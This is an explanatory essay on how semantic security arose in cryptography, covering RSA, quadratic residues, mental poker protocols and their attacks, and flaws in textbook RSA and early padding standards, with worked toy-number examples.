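# Semantic security: how encryption got a computational definition in the early 1980s, and what AI alignment would need for one

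## Public-key encryption and the number theory behind it

Semantic security is a definition of what it means for an encryption scheme to keep a message secret. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali developed it in the early 1980s as graduate students at Berkeley. Roughly, a scheme is semantically secure if an eavesdropper who has the encrypted message (the ciphertext) can't feasibly learn anything about the original that they couldn't have learned without the ciphertext. The public-key ciphers of the 1970s offered only the weaker guarantee that nobody could feasibly recover the whole message. Cryptographers now treat semantic security as the standard definition, and researchers have borrowed its form for database privacy and, more tentatively, for supervising AI systems.

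The background is a cipher from 1978 and some arithmetic with remainders, plus an older result about how much secrecy is possible at all.

### Perfect secrecy and its price

In a traditional cipher the sender and the receiver share a secret key. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon asked how well such a cipher can do against an enemy with unlimited time and computing power. He called the best case perfect secrecy, meaning that for every message M and every ciphertext E, the probability of M is the same after the enemy has seen E as it was before, or P(M | E) = P(M). The smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two equally likely keys. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse. An enemy who intercepts a 0 learns nothing about which message was sent. Perfect secrecy requires many keys, because every message must be able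 to turn into every ciphertext, and for any one message each ciphertext takes a different key. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages. In practice, according to Blömer's *Randomness and Secrecy* (2006), the key must be as long as the message and can be used for only one message.

### Diffie and Hellman's proposal

A shared key also has to reach the other party before the first message does. In the 1970s that meant using a courier or registered mail. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, thought this would keep business off computer networks, since companies often need to write privately to people they have never dealt with. A large network also needs many keys, because n users form (n² − n)/2 pairs. If every pair has its own key, a thousand users need 499,500.

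They proposed splitting the key in two. Each user generates a matched pair, an enciphering key E and a deciphering key D. E goes into a public directory next to the user's name and address, and D never leaves the user's terminal. Anyone can look up E and encrypt a message with it, but only the holder of D can read the result. For this to work, deciphering with D must undo enciphering with E, both operations must be easy to compute, and it must be feasible to generate matched pairs. For the system to be secure, it must also be infeasible to compute D, or an equivalent key, from E.

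Public-key encryption relies on a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without an extra piece of information called the trapdoor. Diffie and Hellman compared it to a combination lock. Someone who knows the combination can open the lock in seconds, while a skilled locksmith would need hours, but a person who forgets the combination loses that advantage.

They did not have a good example. The one they offered encrypts a message, written as a string of n bits, by multiplying it by an n-by-n matrix, and decrypts by multiplying by the inverse matrix. Encryption takes about n² operations and finding the inverse takes about n³, so the attacker does only about n times as much work as the user, far too little to make the system secure. They called the problem of building a public-key system "still largely open".

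They did notice that an enemy with unlimited computing power could break any solution, because the public key determines the private one and the enemy can always find it by searching. Public-key encryption therefore cannot have perfect secrecy in Shannon's sense, and can be secure only against someone whose computing power is limited.

### How RSA works

In February 1978, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published a practical candidate for a trapdoor function, now called RSA after their initials, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. RSA uses modular arithmetic, which is ordinary arithmetic except that after each step you divide by a fixed number n, the modulus, and keep only the remainder. For example, 128 modulo 77 is 51, because 128 = 77 + 51.

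The number 77 will serve as a toy modulus from here on. It protects nothing, but it is small enough to check by hand. Making an RSA key goes like this:

1. Pick two different primes p and q and multiply them to get n. Here 7 × 11 = 77.
2. Compute φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1), the count of numbers below n that share no factor with n. Here 6 × 10 = 60.
3. Pick an exponent e that shares no factor with φ(n). Here e = 7.
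4. Find the exponent d for which e × d leaves remainder 1 on division by φ(n). Here d = 43, since 7 × 43 = 301 = 5 × 60 + 1.

The user publishes n and e, and keeps d and the two primes secret. (Rivest and colleagues actually picked d first and computed e from it, which comes to the same thing.)

A message is a number M below n. The sender encrypts it by computing C = Mᵉ mod n, and the receiver decrypts it by computing Cᵈ mod n. With the toy key, the message 2 becomes 2⁷ = 128, which is 51 modulo 77. Decryption requires 51⁴³ modulo 77, which the receiver can compute quickly by squaring repeatedly and reducing modulo 77 each time. Starting from 51, the squares are 60, 58, 53, 37 and 60, which are the 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th and 32nd powers. Since 43 = 32 + 8 + 2 + 1, the answer is 60 × 53 × 60 × 51 modulo 77, which is 2, the original message.

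This works because, by Euler's theorem, if M shares no factor with n, then M raised to the power φ(n) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Encrypting and then decrypting raises M to the power 301. Since M³⁰¹ = (M⁶⁰)⁵ × M and M⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1, the result is M. By treating the two primes separately, Rivest and colleagues showed that this also holds for messages divisible by 7 or 11.

The trapdoor is the factorisation of n. Anyone who can factor 77 into 7 and 11 can compute 60 and then 43. Nobody knew a fast way to factor a large n, although large primes are easy to find. A user who tries random 100-digit odd numbers will hit a prime after about 115 attempts. Rivest and colleagues recommended an n of 200 digits. They calculated that the fastest factoring method they knew of, at one step per microsecond, would need 74 years for a 100-digit number and 3.8 billion years for a 200-digit one.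 In practice today, n has 2,048 bits or more, which is more than 600 digits.

Some ways of breaking RSA are as hard as factoring. An attacker who learned that φ(77) = 60 could calculate that p + q = 77 − 60 + 1 = 18 and (p − q)² = 18² − 4 × 77 = 16, so p − q = 4 and the primes are 11 and 7. Learning d would also reveal the factors. But an attacker might find a way to undo the e-th power directly, without φ(n), d or the factors. Rivest and colleagues thought it might be possible to prove that any general method of breaking the scheme yields a factoring algorithm, but said they had not done so. No technique was available for proving a cipher secure, so the only test they could see was to let people attack it, and they invited readers to try.

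### Squares modulo a prime, and modulo n

Goldwasser and Micali built their own scheme on a different problem about the same kind of modulus, that of telling squares from non-squares.

Squaring the numbers 1 to 6 modulo 7 gives 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1, so the squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and the non-squares are 3, 5 and 6. Modulo 11, the squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Number theorists call the squares quadratic residues and the non-squares quadratic nonresidues. Modulo an odd prime, exactly half of the nonzero numbers are squares, because each square comes from exactly two numbers, x and −x.

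Raising a number to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo a prime p shows whether it is a square modulo p. A square gives 1, and a non-square gives −1 (that is, p − 1). For example, 6³ = 216 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7, so 6 is a non-square modulo 7. Repeated squaring keeps this test fast even when p has hundreds of digits.

Modulo n = pq, a number is a square exactly when it is a square modulo p and also modulo q. Someone who knows the factors therefore runs the quick test twice. Sixty of the numbers below 77 share no factor with it, and they fall into four groups of equal size:

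| Example | Modulo 7 | Modulo 11 | Jacobi symbol | Square modulo 77? | Numbers of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | square | square | +1 | yes | 15 |
| 2 | square | non-square | −1 | no | 15 |
| 3 | non-square | square | −1 | no | 15 |
| 6 | non-square | non-square | +1 | no | 15 |

The Jacobi symbol in the fourth column is the product of the two test results, counting +1 for a square and −1 for a non-square. Its definition uses the factors of n, but surprisingly, computing it doesn't require them. For odd n, the symbol J(a, n) can be computed by applying two rules repeatedly. If a is even, J(a, n) equals J(a/2, n) times (−1) to the power (n² − 1)/8. If a is odd, J(a, n) equals J(n mod a, a) times (−1) to the power (a − 1)(n − 1)/4. The calculation ends when a reaches 1, where the symbol is +1.

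For J(6, 77), halving 6 contributes −1, because (77² − 1)/8 = 741 is odd. Swapping 3 and 77 contributes +1 and gives J(77, 3), which equals J(2, 3) because 77 leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. Halving that 2 contributes another −1. The product is +1, and the calculation doesn't require knowing that 77 = 7 × 11.

So a person who knows only n can sometimes tell that a number is not a square. If the symbol is −1, the number must have failed one of the two tests, so it is a non-square. If the symbol is +1, the number either passed both tests or failed both, and the person cannot tell which from the symbol. Of the 30 numbers with symbol +1 modulo 77, 15 are squares and 15 are not, so the symbol leaves the person with a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly.

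With a modulus this small, the outsider could square every number and list the results, but at 2,048 bits the list would be far too long to make. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) reported that no efficient procedure was known for deciding whether a number with symbol +1 is a square when the factors of n are secret, and noted that Gauss had discussed the problem in 1801. Factoring n would solve it, but nobody has proved that every other method is slow, so Goldwasser and Micali stated the problem's hardness as an assumption.

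Their scheme requires the user to publish, along with n, one non-square whose Jacobi symbol is +1. In the toy key, that number is y = 6. The rest of the toy key is n = 77, with secret factors 7 and 11, and the RSA exponents e = 7 and d = 43.

### What "hard to invert" leaves out

A function can be hard to invert in general and still reveal part of its input, or even all of it when the input is a structured message such as an English sentence.

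The test for squares gives a simple example of the first problem. Diffie and Hellman had used the function that takes x to gˣ mod p as a candidate for a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. Here p is a large prime and g is a number whose powers run through all the nonzero remainders modulo p. Yet Goldwasser and Micali noted that the last bit of x is easy to get, because x is even exactly when gˣ is a square modulo p. In a small example with p = 11 and g = 2, the input x = 6 gives the output 9. Someone who sees only the 9 can tell that x is even, since 9 is a square modulo 11. The function therefore doesn't protect a sender who needs to hide that last bit, even if the rest of x is safe.

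Blömer's example of a structured message is an encrypted note that a company sends its staff every morning, in which only the password changes. The hardness assumption behind RSA concerns numbers chosen at random, and this note isn't random. An attacker who knows most of the text has a different and possibly much easier problem, and researchers have found attacks on RSA for messages of this type.

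In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) compared a trapdoor function to a handkerchief over the face. The handkerchief won't fool the wearer's mother, and strangers can still see the wearer's height and hair colour. According to MIT News, the two began by toying with the question of how to play poker securely over the telephone, a game in which a single leaked fact about a card can matter.

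The main dates are these:

- **1976:** Diffie and Hellman propose public-key encryption.
- **1978:** Rivest and colleagues publish RSA.
- **1979:** Michael Rabin describes a variant of RSA and proves that inverting its function is as hard as factoring. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman issue a memo on "mental poker", a way to deal cards without a deck.
- **December 1981:** Goldwasser and Micali write a first Berkeley memorandum, on encrypting a message bit by bit.
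- **May 1982:** Goldwasser and Micali present their conference paper in San Francisco.
- **1984:** The full version, *Probabilistic Encryption*, appears in the *Journal of Computer and System Sciences*.

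## Finding a leak: the mental poker protocol

Robert Floyd, then at Stanford, asked whether two people could play a fair game of poker over the telephone, without cards. Chess players can play without a board by calling out their moves, because both may know the whole position, but poker players must hide their hands from each other. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg had tried playing poker without cards on a skiing holiday in 1933, each calling out an imaginary hand, but *Poker Protocols* (Fortune and Merritt, 1985) reports that the attempt was unsuccessful.

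Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979), the inventors of RSA, took up Floyd's question in *Mental Poker*. They assumed that either player would cheat if possible. They wanted a deal in which each player learns their own cards and nothing about the other's, no card turns up in both hands, and all hands are equally likely. After the game, each player should be able to check that the other played fairly. They proved that no such deal is possible if the players have unlimited computing power, then described one that relies on the encryption being too hard to break in practice.

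### Why a fair deal is impossible

In the proof, Alice and Bob each get one card from a three-card deck of X, Y and Z. Suppose that after exchanging some messages, Alice holds X and Bob holds Y. Both made private random choices along the way, so other deals could have produced the same messages. The next step is to list the cards that Alice could be holding, given those messages.

If X is the only card Alice could hold given the messages, Bob can find it by running through every private choice she might have made and keeping the ones that fit the messages. If she could hold any of the three cards, she might hold the same card as Bob, whichever he has, so the deal can't guarantee that they get different cards. The list of cards she could hold must therefore have exactly two cards, and by the same argument so must Bob's. But two lists of two cards from a deck of three must overlap. Each player's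 card depends only on the messages and that player's own private choices, so the same messages could leave both players holding the shared card.

This argument assumes that Bob has time to finish his search. In the protocol Shamir and colleagues then described, the messages do determine Alice's hand, but Bob would have to break a code to work it out. They left readers to reconcile the argument with the protocol, hinting that the answer lay in the enormous difficulty of breaking the code. Public-key encryption is likewise secure only against someone who doesn't have time to break it.

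### The 1979 deal

The protocol needs an unusual cipher, one that lets two people encrypt the same message one after the other and then remove their encryptions in either order. Michael Rabin compared this to a box with two padlocks on its clasp, where either owner can take off their lock first.

Exponentiation modulo a prime behaves this way. Alice and Bob agree on a large prime p and a number for each card. Each then picks a secret exponent that shares no factor with p − 1 as a key, and encrypts a card by raising its number to that power modulo p. If the keys are A and B, encrypting a card M with both gives M to the power AB modulo p, whoever goes first. Unlike in RSA, the encrypting exponent has to stay secret, because anyone who knows it and p can compute the decrypting exponent.

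The deal goes like this:

1. Bob encrypts all 52 cards with his key, shuffles them and sends them to Alice.
2. Alice picks five and sends them back. Bob decrypts them, and they are his hand.
3. Alice picks five others, adds her own encryption to each and sends them to Bob.
4. Bob removes his encryption from these five and returns them.
5. Alice removes hers and reads her hand.

For example, let p = 23, with Bob's key 3 and Alice's key 5. The exponents that undo them are 15 and 9, since 3 × 15 and 5 × 9 both equal 45, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 22. Suppose Alice picks the card 2 for herself. Bob has already encrypted it as 2³ = 8, and Alice encrypts 8 as 8⁵, which is 16 modulo 23. Bob raises 16 to the power 15 and gets 9, without seeing the card. Alice then raises 9 to the power 9 and gets 2.

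If a player wants more cards later, the two repeat the procedure. At the end they reveal their keys so each can check which cards the other had.

Shamir and colleagues listed five conditions for the cipher. Three require that it encrypt, decrypt, and give the same result whichever of two keys is applied first. The other two, which concern security, require that it be infeasible to compute a key from a card and its encrypted version, and infeasible to find two keys that turn two different cards into the same ciphertext. Without the last condition, Bob could reveal a false key at the end and claim a better hand.

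### Lipton's attack

Neither security condition requires encryption to hide everything about a card. Lipton (2010) recalled in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* that he saw a problem as soon as he got the paper, because encryption doesn't change whether a card's number is a square modulo p.

Raising a square to any power gives another square, because the k-th power of y² is the square of yᵏ. Raising a non-square to an odd power k gives a non-square, because the quick test for squares gives −1 for the card and therefore (−1)ᵏ = −1 for the encrypted card. Every key is odd because it can't share a factor with p − 1, which is even.

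Suppose p = 23 and Bob's key is 3. The card 2 is a square, since 5² = 25 leaves remainder 2. Bob encrypts it as 2³ = 8, which is also a square, since 10² = 100 leaves remainder 8. The card 5 is a non-square, and Bob encrypts it as 5³ = 125, which leaves remainder 10, another non-square.

Suppose the whole deck is 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 11. Alice receives 4, 8, 10, 18, 20 and 21 in shuffled order. She tests each number and finds that 4, 8 and 18 are squares. The squares in the original deck are 2, 3 and 4, so she deals Bob's cards from 4, 8 and 18 and keeps the others for herself. She hasn't found Bob's key, and she can't tell the cards within either group apart, but every card she keeps beats every card she gives him. Bob can use the same test on Alice's cards. In the earlier deal he saw her card as 9, which is a square, so he could tell that she had picked a 2, 3 or 4.

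In a real deck, about half the cards will be squares, and which ones depends on how the players turned the card names into numbers. The split needn't follow suit or rank, but both players can work it out before the game, so each encrypted card reveals about one bit of information.

### Repairs

Lipton wrote to Rivest, who replied by return mail with a fix. The fix stopped the dealer (the player who picks the cards, here Alice) from controlling who got the aces. But the other player could still learn a few bits of information about the dealer's hand, which Lipton considered plenty to win in the long run. He wrote a paper on how to cheat for an American Mathematical Society course in January 1981.

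Another repair is to choose 52 card numbers that are all squares, so that the test gives the same answer for every card. Fortune and Merritt report that Lipton also discussed this repair and warned that it still did not guarantee security.

Coppersmith's *Cheating at Mental Poker* (1985) showed that squareness was the simplest case of a more general leak. Every card equals gᵗ modulo p, where g is a fixed number and t depends on the card. Encrypting the card with key a multiplies t by a. In the small example with g = 5, the card 2 is 5², and Bob's key 3 turns it into 8, which is 5⁶. When p is large, nobody can feasibly find t. But if p − 1 is divisible by a fairly small number q, a player can find the remainder when t is divided by q. For q = 2, this remainder shows whether t is even, and t is even exactly when the card is a square.

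With a larger q, the cheater learns much more. She computes the remainders for the 52 known cards and for the 52 encrypted ones. By comparing the two lists, she can usually work out the remainder of the secret key a and undo its effect on the second list. This identifies every card whose remainder is unique. Coppersmith estimated the expected number of such cards at 52 × e^(−51/q), which is at least nine when q is above 30. The computation is feasible for q up to about 10¹², and if the players choose p at random, p − 1 has a prime factor in that range about 87% of the time.

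The players can avoid this by choosing p so that p − 1 is twice a prime and making all the cards squares. But Coppersmith had found another way to cheat, which exploits padding. In the character code he used, "THREE OF DIAMONDS" is only 136 bits long, too short for a safe p, so players would naturally pad the names with random bits. Suppose the padding makes up half of each card and the cheater gets to choose it. She picks it so that known multiplication rules, all involving the two of clubs, connect most of the other cards in pairs. Encryption preserves multiplication, so the same rules hold between the encrypted cards. She tries the 2,652 ordered pairs of encrypted cards until one fits, and after a few thousand multiplications she knows the order of the whole deck.

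Coppersmith called the protocol "fairly fragile", because changes that look harmless can let a player cheat. A stronger criticism is that nobody could have known when to stop repairing it. Each repair blocked a test that somebody had already thought of, and passing every known test is no evidence that a deck will pass the next one.

### Tossing a coin by telephone

Goldwasser and Micali abandoned ciphers that can be applied in either order. Their 1982 protocol combines single-bit encryption with coin tossing over the telephone, a problem their teacher Manuel Blum had worked on at Berkeley.

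In *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981), Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and need to decide who gets the car. Alice could choose a secret number x, send Bob f(x) for some function f that is hard to invert, and let him guess whether x is even or odd. But f might still reveal whether x is even, as gˣ mod p does. Blum did not want to assume that a function hiding every such property exists, because it might not.

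He used squaring modulo n, where n is the product of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Bob chooses n, which is 77 in a toy example, and keeps its factors secret. If Alice chooses x = 2, she sends Bob its square, 4. Four numbers have the square 4 modulo 77. Two of them, 2 and 75, have Jacobi symbol −1, and the other two, 9 and 68, have symbol +1. Bob guesses the symbol of Alice's number, and even with unlimited computing power he has only a one in two chance of being right. Alice then reveals x, and they both know whether he guessed right.

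Alice would cheat by waiting for his guess and then claiming to have chosen 9. But anyone who knows both 2 and 9 can subtract them to get 7, a factor of 77. So with a large n, she can't find the other kind of root unless she can factor n.

### The 1982 deal

In Goldwasser and Micali's protocol, each player shuffles and encrypts a complete deck. Six bits are enough to number 52 cards, so each encrypted card consists of six numbers, one for each bit, and each number is a square or a non-square with Jacobi symbol +1. Every card has its own modulus, and only the player who made the deck knows the factors.

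To draw a card from Bob's deck, Alice has to get the factors of one modulus without Bob finding out which. They go through all 52 cards:

1. Using coin tosses, Bob gives Alice a random number x that he can't see himself.
2. Alice sends him the square of x modulo that card's modulus, together with a Jacobi symbol. For the card she wants, she sends the opposite of x's symbol. For every other card, she sends the true one.
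3. Bob, who knows the factors, finds the square roots and returns one with the symbol she sent.

For the other 51 cards, Alice gets back the root she already had, which doesn't help her factor the modulus. For the card she wants, she gets a root of the other kind, factors the modulus as in the coin toss, and reads the card's six bits. Bob can't tell which card that was. Alice then deletes the same card from her own encrypted deck so that Bob can't draw it. He sees which position she deletes but can't decrypt the card there. After the game, both players release all their factors and check each other's play.

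This is a lot of work for one card, but it came with a kind of proof that the 1979 deal lacked. Suppose Alice can efficiently answer some yes-or-no question about a single card from Bob's newly published deck, with a 1% advantage over guessing. Goldwasser and Micali proved that she could then tell squares from non-squares modulo a number she can't factor, which they assumed to be infeasible. The proof works for any such question, including ones nobody has thought of. In the 1982 paper they proved this only for one card in a new deck, and promised a full proof for sets of cards and later stages of the game.

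The protocol also works only for two players. Fortune and Merritt explained that if a third player, Charles, draws from Bob's deck, he may get a card that Alice already holds, and if he draws from Alice's deck, he may get one of Bob's. Barany and Furedi (1983), in *Mental Poker*, found a method for three or more players, but any two players can pool what they know and read everyone's hand.

### Where the idea came from

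There is evidence that Lipton's attack influenced the later definition of security. The introduction to Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 paper cites the problems he found, and notes that Shamir and colleagues couldn't prove that their scheme hid partial information. In a later talk, *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, Goldwasser added that Lipton suspected any encoding of the 1979 type would leak, and that this gave her and Micali, then students, their open problem. Lipton's own recollection is weaker evidence. He remembers a lunch in San Francisco at which the two told Richard Karp, who had supervised their 1982 research, how important the cheating paper had been to their thinking about semantic security.

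In *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Shafi Goldwasser* (Rosen, 2017), Goldwasser began the story earlier, when Blum put the coin-tossing problem to his class. Her idea was that Alice would choose x and send gˣ modulo p, and Bob would guess, for instance, whether x was above or below p/2. To show that the toss was fair, she and Micali had to prove that Bob couldn't guess better than 50-50. Their proof contained a bug. She called this "the beginning of a lot of cryptography".

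The coin problem had led Goldwasser and Micali to ask whether an opponent could do better than guessing before they started on poker. Lipton's attack gave them a reason to ask the same question about every fact concerning a card. In *Interview with Silvio Micali* (Ibaraki, 2016), Micali doesn't mention Lipton and emphasizes the size of the deck. A long message is hard to guess, but a card is one of only 52 known possibilities. They decided to make the problem harder by encrypting a single bit. This forced them to use randomness, because otherwise anyone could encrypt a 0 and a 1 and compare the results with the ciphertext.

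According to Rosen's interview, Micali suggested looking for a yes-or-no question that nobody could answer better than by guessing, and Goldwasser thought of squares modulo n while sitting in a seminar on something else. They asked the number theorist Lehmer how he would tell a square from a non-square. He said he would bet on "square" if the number was small, because there are many small perfect squares, but that he wasn't a betting man. (The advantage from this turned out to be too small to matter.)

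At that point they still thought of the method as a way to encode cards and hadn't realised it was encryption. They could show that nobody could tell an encoded 0 from an encoded 1. Karp then asked about other partial information, which might involve several bits at once. To answer him, they first had to define partial information, and they settled on any function that sorts the possible cards into groups. They then proved that anyone who could compute such a function from an encoded card better than by guessing could also recover the card's individual bits.

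## Testing a deterministic scheme: textbook RSA

Lipton's attack on the 1979 card deal used a property that encryption left unchanged. The same approach works on textbook RSA, in which the sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power e modulo n and sends the result. Textbook RSA is deterministic. The sender adds nothing random, so each message has exactly one ciphertext under a given public key.

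### What anyone can learn from a ciphertext

With the toy key (n = 77, e = 7), the message 5 becomes 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves remainder 47 when divided by 77. The result is the same every time, so an eavesdropper who intercepts 47 and suspects that the message was 5 can encrypt 5 with the public key and compare. A match proves the guess right, and the eavesdropper needs neither the factors of 77 nor the secret exponent.

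Rivest and colleagues had noticed that an enemy could try every possible message in this way, but expected there to be far too many to try. That's true if the message could be any 200-digit number, but a yes-or-no answer leaves only two possibilities, and a four-digit PIN leaves 10,000. PINs are a realistic case, since *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, 1996) lists them with credit card numbers among the small items that people encrypted with public keys.

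Encryption also preserves the Jacobi symbol, because e is always odd, like the keys in the card deal. The message 5 and its ciphertext 47 both have symbol −1. The eavesdropper can compute the symbol without knowing the factors of 77, and so learns one bit about the message even when the message is too random to guess.

An eavesdropper can also detect repeated messages. If the ciphertext 47 appears on Monday and again on Thursday, the eavesdropper knows that the same message was sent twice. If the company bought shares just after Monday's message, the eavesdropper can guess what will happen on Thursday. Long messages have to be sent in several blocks, so repeated blocks within one message are visible too.

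A few messages, always including 0, 1 and n − 1, encrypt to themselves. A formula from Menezes and colleagues shows that every key leaves at least nine messages unchanged, and that the toy key leaves 21 of its 77 unchanged, including 10. With large random primes, such messages are a tiny fraction of the total, so they hardly matter unless the sender uses 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes".

Replacing RSA with another deterministic function would not solve the problem. Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that any such function reveals at least one property of the message, namely whether it encrypts to an even number. With the toy key, 4 has this property because it encrypts to 60, and 5 doesn't. A property like this can matter even if it looks useless. Before Lipton's attack, it was hard to imagine a poker player caring whether the number for a card was a square.

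### One message to several people

RSA encryption is faster when the exponent e is small. With e = 3, it takes only one squaring and one multiplication, and Menezes and colleagues reported in 1996 that this exponent was common. But using it is dangerous if the sender encrypts the same message for three people.

Suppose the three have the moduli 55, 391 and 1,189, all with e = 3, and the message is 12. Its cube is 1,728, and dividing 1,728 by each modulus leaves the remainders 23, 164 and 539, which are the three ciphertexts. Exactly one number below 55 × 391 × 1,189 (about 25.6 million) leaves those three remainders, and the eavesdropper can find it quickly with the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard way of combining remainders. That number must be 1,728, because the message is smaller than each modulus, so its cube is smaller than their product. The eavesdropper then takes the ordinary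 cube root of 1,728 and recovers the message, 12.

This works just as well with moduli of 200 digits. Cube roots are hard to find only in modular arithmetic, and combining the three ciphertexts undoes the modular reduction. The eavesdropper doesn't need to factor a modulus or learn a secret key.

Adding each recipient's name or a time stamp to the message doesn't solve the problem. According to Menezes and colleagues, Johan Håstad showed that an eavesdropper can still recover the message if the versions differ in a known linear way, such as by a known number added to each. The attack takes more than e(e + 1)/2 versions, so seven are enough when e = 3. Both attacks are much harder with e = 65,537, the other popular choice. The simple attack then needs 65,537 recipients of the identical message, and the linear one needs more than two billion versions by Håstad's formula.

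With e = 3, a short message isn't safe even if it is sent to only one person. If its cube is smaller than n, reducing modulo n leaves the cube unchanged, so an eavesdropper can recover the message by taking the cube root of the ciphertext. With a 512-bit modulus, this exposes every message of up to 170 bits.

Rivest and colleagues had guarded against this in 1978. They told users to choose new keys if e was less than the base-2 logarithm of n, so that every message except 0 and 1 would exceed n when raised to the power e, and so "wrap around". For a 200-digit modulus, that rules out any exponent below about 664. People who later used e = 3 for speed ignored this advice.

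### Short session keys

In practice, most RSA messages were random keys rather than PINs or English sentences. RSA is much slower than a shared-key cipher, so senders usually pick a random key for a shared-key cipher, called a session key, send it with RSA, and encrypt everything else with the faster cipher. Rivest and colleagues suggested doing this with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the US government's new shared-key cipher.

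This defends well against the simple leaks. A random 128-bit key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all, and the sender picks a new one each time, so repeats aren't a concern. The Jacobi symbol still leaks one bit, but that saves a searcher at most half the work.

The remaining problem is that RSA's hardness assumption doesn't cover session keys. It applies to numbers chosen at random from the whole range below n, and a session key is very small compared with n. Under a 2,048-bit modulus, a 64-bit key has at least 1,984 leading zeros, which a random number below n almost never has.

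Boneh, Joux and Nguyen (2000), in *Why Textbook ElGamal and RSA Encryption Are Insecure*, showed how to exploit this for any exponent. The attack works because RSA preserves multiplication. With the toy key, 2 encrypts to 51 and 3 encrypts to 31, and 51 × 31 leaves remainder 41, which is the ciphertext of 6. A similar attack works on common versions of ElGamal, another public-key scheme.

Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts 41 and hopes the message is a product of two small numbers. She makes a table of the ciphertexts of small numbers, including 51 for 2 and 31 for 3. Then she divides 41 by each of them, modulo 77, and checks whether the result is in the table. Dividing by 51 gives 31, the ciphertext of 3, so the message is 2 × 3 = 6.

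For a 64-bit key, the attacker makes a 34-gigabyte table of the ciphertexts of all numbers up to 2³² and then tries up to 2³² divisions. This takes about 2 × 2³², or 8.6 billion, modular exponentiations, whereas a plain search would have to cover 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible keys. The attack works only if the key is a product of two numbers that are both small enough for the table. Boneh and colleagues found by experiment that about 18% of 64-bit keys meet this condition. Four times as much computation raises the success rate to 35%.

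They also ran the attack on 40-bit keys, with a 512-bit modulus and e = 65,537. One 500 MHz workstation took three minutes to make the table and then less than ten minutes per message. A larger table raised the success rate from 18% to 39%, and the total time was under 40 minutes.

An 18% success rate is very bad for a cipher. A company that sends a hundred session keys in a day would lose about 18 of them, and an attacker can reuse the same table for every message under the same public key. Longer session keys protect against this attack, which would take about 2⁶⁵ exponentiations on a 128-bit key. But they don't help if e = 3 and the modulus has 2,048 bits. The cube of even a 256-bit key has at most 768 bits, so it is smaller than the modulus, and an eavesdropper can recover the key by taking an ordinary cube root.

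### What the 1978 paper claimed

None of these attacks contradicts the security analysis in the original RSA paper, where Rivest and colleagues considered only attacks that would let someone decrypt every message, such as factoring n or finding d.

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman cited failed attacks as evidence of security. They considered IBM's 17 person-years of failed attempts to break DES a kind of certification, though they noted that DES's security was in dispute. Famous mathematicians, including Fermat and Legendre, had worked on factoring over the previous three hundred years. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman concluded that this work had already partially "certified" RSA, and that people could use it with reasonable confidence once it had survived enough further attacks.

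Three centuries of failed attempts are good evidence that factoring is hard, but an eavesdropper doesn't need to factor anything to guess a PIN or to recover a short key by taking a cube root. The RSA paper had no definition of security that settled whether these attacks counted as breaking RSA. In *Proofs Probable*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Rivest later described much of the work before Goldwasser and Micali's as heuristic, and said that many people were surprised that encryption needs randomness.

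### What the standards specified

One early specification, Linn's (1989) *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail*, did allow unpadded RSA in a proposed system for encrypted email. The sender would encrypt the text with DES and the DES key with RSA, using an exponent of 3 or 65,537. For a message to one person, the sender would add zeros to the left of the key before encrypting it. Leading zeros don't change the number, so this is textbook RSA.

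Linn knew about the danger of sending one key to several people. If more than one recipient used the exponent 3, he recommended putting a different 64-bit random number in front of the key for each, citing a 1988 article on protocol failures. He recommended no random bits for a single recipient.

That was a serious mistake, though the document doesn't mention the problem. A DES key takes up 64 bits, so its cube has at most 192, far fewer than any reasonable RSA modulus. Anyone who intercepted such a message to a recipient with e = 3 could recover the key by taking a cube root. The random number recommended for several recipients blocked the attack that the specification's author had read about, but it didn't reliably block this simpler one. One copy of the number makes the padded key 128 bits long, and its cube has at most 384 bits, which still fits below a 512-bit modulus.

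This document was a draft of an optional standard. It is not evidence that any mail program worked this way, and it does not show that unpadded RSA was common in 1980s products. *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail* (Balenson, 1993) replaced it in February 1993.

The replacement used padding compatible with PKCS #1, a standard from RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company that sold RSA software. Kaliski (1998), in *PKCS #1*, republished version 1.5 of that standard for internet use. Its companion documents date from November 1993. To encrypt a key, the sender builds a block as long as the modulus, made up of:

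1. a zero byte, which keeps the number below n
2. a byte with the value 2, which marks the block as encrypted data
3. at least eight random bytes, none of them zero
4. another zero byte, which shows where the padding ends
5. the key itself.

With a 512-bit modulus and an 8-byte DES key, 53 of the 64 bytes are random. This makes guessing infeasible, since even eight such bytes have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. The padding also stops the cube-root attack, because the padded number is almost as long as n.

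Kaliski justified the random bytes by citing Håstad's results and the danger that an attacker would try all possible blocks. Both are good reasons, but they cover only known attacks, and the standard had no proof that the padding would stop others. Menezes and colleagues criticized random padding in general on the same grounds. With enough random bits, it blocks the known attacks in practice, but it usually comes without a proof that it resists new ones.

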